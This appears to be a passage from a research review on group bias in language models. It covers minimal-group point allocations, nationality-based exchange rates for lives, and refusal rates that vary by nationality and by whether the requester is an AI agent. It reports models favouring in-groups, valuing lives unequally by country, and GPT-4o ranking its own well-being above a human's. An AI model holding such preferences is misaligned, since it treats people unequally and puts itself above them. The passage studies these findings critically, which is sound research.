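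| Model | Label, costless task | Label, costly task | Added by history, costly task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.55 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.86 | 1.55 | 4.76 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.62 | 2.45 | 4.09 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.68 | 2.24 | 5.10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
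| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

When agents could not keep points for themselves, GPT-5.6 Terra gave nearly everything to its own side because of a meaningless label. Tajfel's schoolboys, who could not reward themselves either, were far more moderate. Chen attributes the model's extreme favouritism largely to the task, because once agents could keep points, the label's effect fell sharply in every model where it had been large.

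Part of that fall reflects how many points agents kept for themselves. Without a history, agents on most models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points. An agent that keeps seven can favour its own group by at most 3, by giving it all the remaining points. In one of Chen's tests, agents kept about four points and the label made a difference of about 2.6 points in how they divided the other six, which implies a split of roughly 4.3 to 1.7 in favour of their own group. That is a clear preference, though milder than giving one side everything.

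When Chen deleted the sentence saying that the models would receive nothing, the share of all-or-nothing splits fell from more than half to a quarter. Unlike people, the models showed the strongest favouritism when they had nothing to gain, so the expectation of a return can't easily explain their favouritism. They may have inferred from a prompt about two teams that they were supposed to take sides.

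### Copying what the group does

In the costly task, past rounds mattered more than labels. On 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, a log of those rounds increased favouritism by about 3.5 to 8 points, and the effect extended to strangers with the same label. Agents with a history kept fewer points and so had more to distribute unequally, which means the arithmetic works in the opposite direction here. On some smaller and mid-sized models, the effect also depends on how the prompt is written. It disappeared on GPT-4.1 mini when Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose.

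To find out what the agents took from the log, Chen replaced it with invented histories. In one, each group favoured itself. In another, everybody divided the points equally, and in a third, the agent's own group favoured the other side. The next decisions were costly, with labels hidden but the other agents recognisable from the log:

| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split equally | Own group favoured the other |
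|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.06 | 0.20 | −0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 |

The agents copied what they had seen, even when this meant favouring the other side. If they had been attached to their groups, they would have favoured their own side at least somewhat, whatever history they had seen. Chen concludes that the favouritism is conformity rather than group identity.

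GPT-6 Astra's results show why the first table can mislead. Astra looked fair there, splitting the points equally in 590 of 592 replies after real rounds. But it had opened every game with an equal split, so those replies all followed a history of equal splits. When Chen supplied a history of favouritism, Astra took sides almost as strongly as many of the models that had looked biased. It would probably stay fair in a society of its own copies, but it might not among partisans.

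Claude Opus 5.5 was more resistant. It copied generosity towards the other group but largely did not copy favouritism towards its own. Chen suggests that a model can have a built-in reluctance to favour its own side. If so, this is the closest the experiments come to showing impartiality that does not depend on how those around a model behave. However, Chen tested only eight societies per condition and left out the most capable Claude model.

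### No simple trend with capability

Earlier research that Chen cites reported that more capable models favoured their own group more. The older OpenAI models roughly fit this pattern, with the label's effect in the costless task rising from 1.55 in GPT-4.1 nano to 9.24 in GPT-5.4. The pattern breaks in the newer models, where the effect ranges from 4.68 to 9.57 across the three GPT-5.6 models and is zero in GPT-6 Astra. Among the Claude models, the small Haiku 4.5 shows a bias that the larger Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 do not.

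With the invented histories, Astra and Sonnet can still become partisan and Opus hardly does, which also rules out a pattern in which favouritism rises with capability and then disappears. A model's default behaviour, its tendency to conform and its general ability can evidently vary separately. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, but it would also be expected if developers had trained their models differently.

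Capability made a clearer difference when a group label conflicted with an individual's record. Chen wrote histories in which one insider had been stingy to the agent and one outsider had been generous. Eleven of the 15 OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider, while the four smallest still favoured the insider. When the labels were visible, some mid-sized models moved back towards the insider. Stronger models seem better at keeping track of who did what, which lets them treat people as individuals. That makes them fairer to a generous outsider, but it doesn't mean they care about outsiders who have done nothing for them.

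How much the models gave depended less on the recipient's need than on what had happened in earlier rounds. Before the first round, 11 of the 15 models gave the poorer of two strangers between 1.1 and 2.1 points more than the richer one. After ten rounds, the recipient's wealth made almost no difference for most models.

Chen's results also give a reason not to take agents' stated attitudes at face value. In one experiment with three teams, a rival team excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's team for five rounds. No agents run by GPT-4.1 or GPT-6 Astra said they would switch teams when Chen asked, but all of them left when Chen offered to let them go in exchange for three of their ten points, which were worthless outside the game. Across these and other models, most agents that left joined the neutral third team.

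### Lives and nationalities

Few developers would deliberately train a model to value some nationalities more than others, and most models deny having such preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for them indirectly. They gave models many pairs of outcomes, such as different numbers of lives in different countries, and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

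To turn these choices into numbers, the researchers assumed that each outcome has an average utility, μ, and some random variation with variance σ². The probability that a model prefers outcome x to outcome y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts the gap between the two averages into a probability, using the bell curve. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utilities of different numbers of lives:

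U(N) = a × ln N + c

Here a sets how fast utility grows with the number of lives, N, and c raises or lowers a country's whole curve. Each tenfold increase in N adds the same utility, so going from 100,000 lives to a million adds no more than going from ten to a hundred. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of the numbers of lives at which their utilities are equal. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life.

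The logarithm can turn a small preference into a large ratio, so such an exchange rate doesn't necessarily reflect an extreme bias. Suppose that two countries have the same a and that every σ² is 1. An exchange rate of ten to one then requires a utility gap of a × ln 10. If a is 1, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life 95% of the time. If a is only 0.1, it would do so 56% of the time, but the exchange rate would still be ten to one. A model that hardly responds to the number of lives can therefore appear to trade them at extreme rates even if it is nearly indifferent between countries.

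The spacing between outcomes on the curves comes from how reliably the model chose one over another. Its answers gave only the preferred outcome, not the strength of the preference, so the curves also don't show that a model rates a million deaths as only slightly worse than a hundred thousand. Mazeika and colleagues partly address this problem. They found that in larger models, the utility of a gamble was close to the probability-weighted average utility of its possible results, which suggests that the spacing does carry some information about strength of preference.

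### Preferences that depend on the task

Mazeika and colleagues argue that models have value systems that are coherent and become more so as models grow. If so, the exchange rates should stay about the same whatever the model is doing. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, using five models and more than 1.2 million choices. They asked the question on its own or embedded it in a task, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

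The broad order of outcomes stayed the same, but the exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size would turn a rate of ten lives to one into about four to one or 25 to one. Rewording the question had much less effect than changing the task. Earlier researchers had mostly varied the wording, which explains how they could find the preferences stable.

Trhlik and colleagues also asked the models to compare countries on questions such as which has "better vibes" or is more democratic. All five leaned further towards rich countries than their average when answering the bare question, and further towards poorer countries when writing a video script. The task affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most and the small Llama 3.1 8B the least. Comparing countries in this way is very different from deciding whom to rescue, but the result suggests that a test without context measures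 a model's preferences near one end of their range.

Donation experiments point in a different direction from GPT-4o's exchange rates. The models Raiyan tested gave an average of $4.08 to identified victims in places such as the United States and $3.80 to those in places such as sub-Saharan Africa. Most of this gap came from one small OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, which gave $4.53 to the first group and $2.76 to the second. When the appeals contained only statistics, the difference was eight cents.

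Models' refusals also vary with nationality. Martorell and colleagues wrote versions of their requests in which the user and the person affected had different nationalities. When one party would gain power at the other's expense, the odds of refusal were 16% lower if the American would lose power than if the American would gain it. When the user would gain power and nobody would lose any, the models favoured Americans slightly. The models also refused users from China more often than users from the United States, even when the request had nothing to do with power.

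These biases are small. Raw refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points between the American and Chinese sides. The biases were also similar in the 12 American and 12 Chinese models, so the models did not simply favor their makers' countries. The American who loses power may get less protection because models treat the United States as strong enough already, but the experiment did not test this.

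The three methods give different results on whether models favour Americans. They used different models and different questions, so nobody can tell how much each difference contributes. There is good evidence that nationality affects what models do, but little evidence that they have a fixed ranking of whose lives matter most.

### Humans, AI agents and capability

An AI system could also divide the world into machines and people. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave 64 agents a 13-column version of Tajfel's matrices. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. In one matrix, the middle column gave each recipient 12 points, and lower-numbered columns gave the insider more and the outsider less. When both groups consisted of agents, the average choice was close to column 4, which gave the insider 15 points and the outsider 9.

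When the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, the bias disappeared and the average choice returned almost to the middle. Despite the paper's title, the agents treated humans as an out-group only after the researchers led them to doubt that the humans were real. This restraint towards people is reassuring, but it depends on the agents' belief about who is human, which may be wrong. The result also comes from one small, older model in a task where the allocator gives up nothing by its choice.

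Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's stated preferences ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AI systems above that of some people. These rankings come from the same fitted curves as the exchange rates between countries, so the same doubts apply.

Language models are less willing to help AI agents than people. When Martorell and colleagues rewrote requests so that the user claimed to be an AI agent, refusals rose from 21.8% to 29.7% for requests to take power from someone else, and from 20.3% to 23.3% for requests that shifted nobody's power. Refusals nearly doubled when the agent wanted to take power from one individual.

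This bias against AI agents was stronger in more capable models, as measured by two tests of knowledge and reasoning. With each standard deviation increase in capability, the odds of refusing an agent relative to the odds of refusing a human rose by about 20%. The trend appeared in requests about power but not in other requests. The evidence is not very strong, because the difference in trend between the two groups of requests was not statistically significant, and the link with capability disappeared when models were weighted equally instead of by how many of their decisions changed.

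Even if the trend is real, it does not necessarily mean that more capable models care about fewer beings. An AI agent that seeks power over people is a recognised danger, and refusing to help it protects the people who would lose out. Martorell and colleagues note that some people would want models to have this bias, but that it also gives agents a reason to pose as humans.
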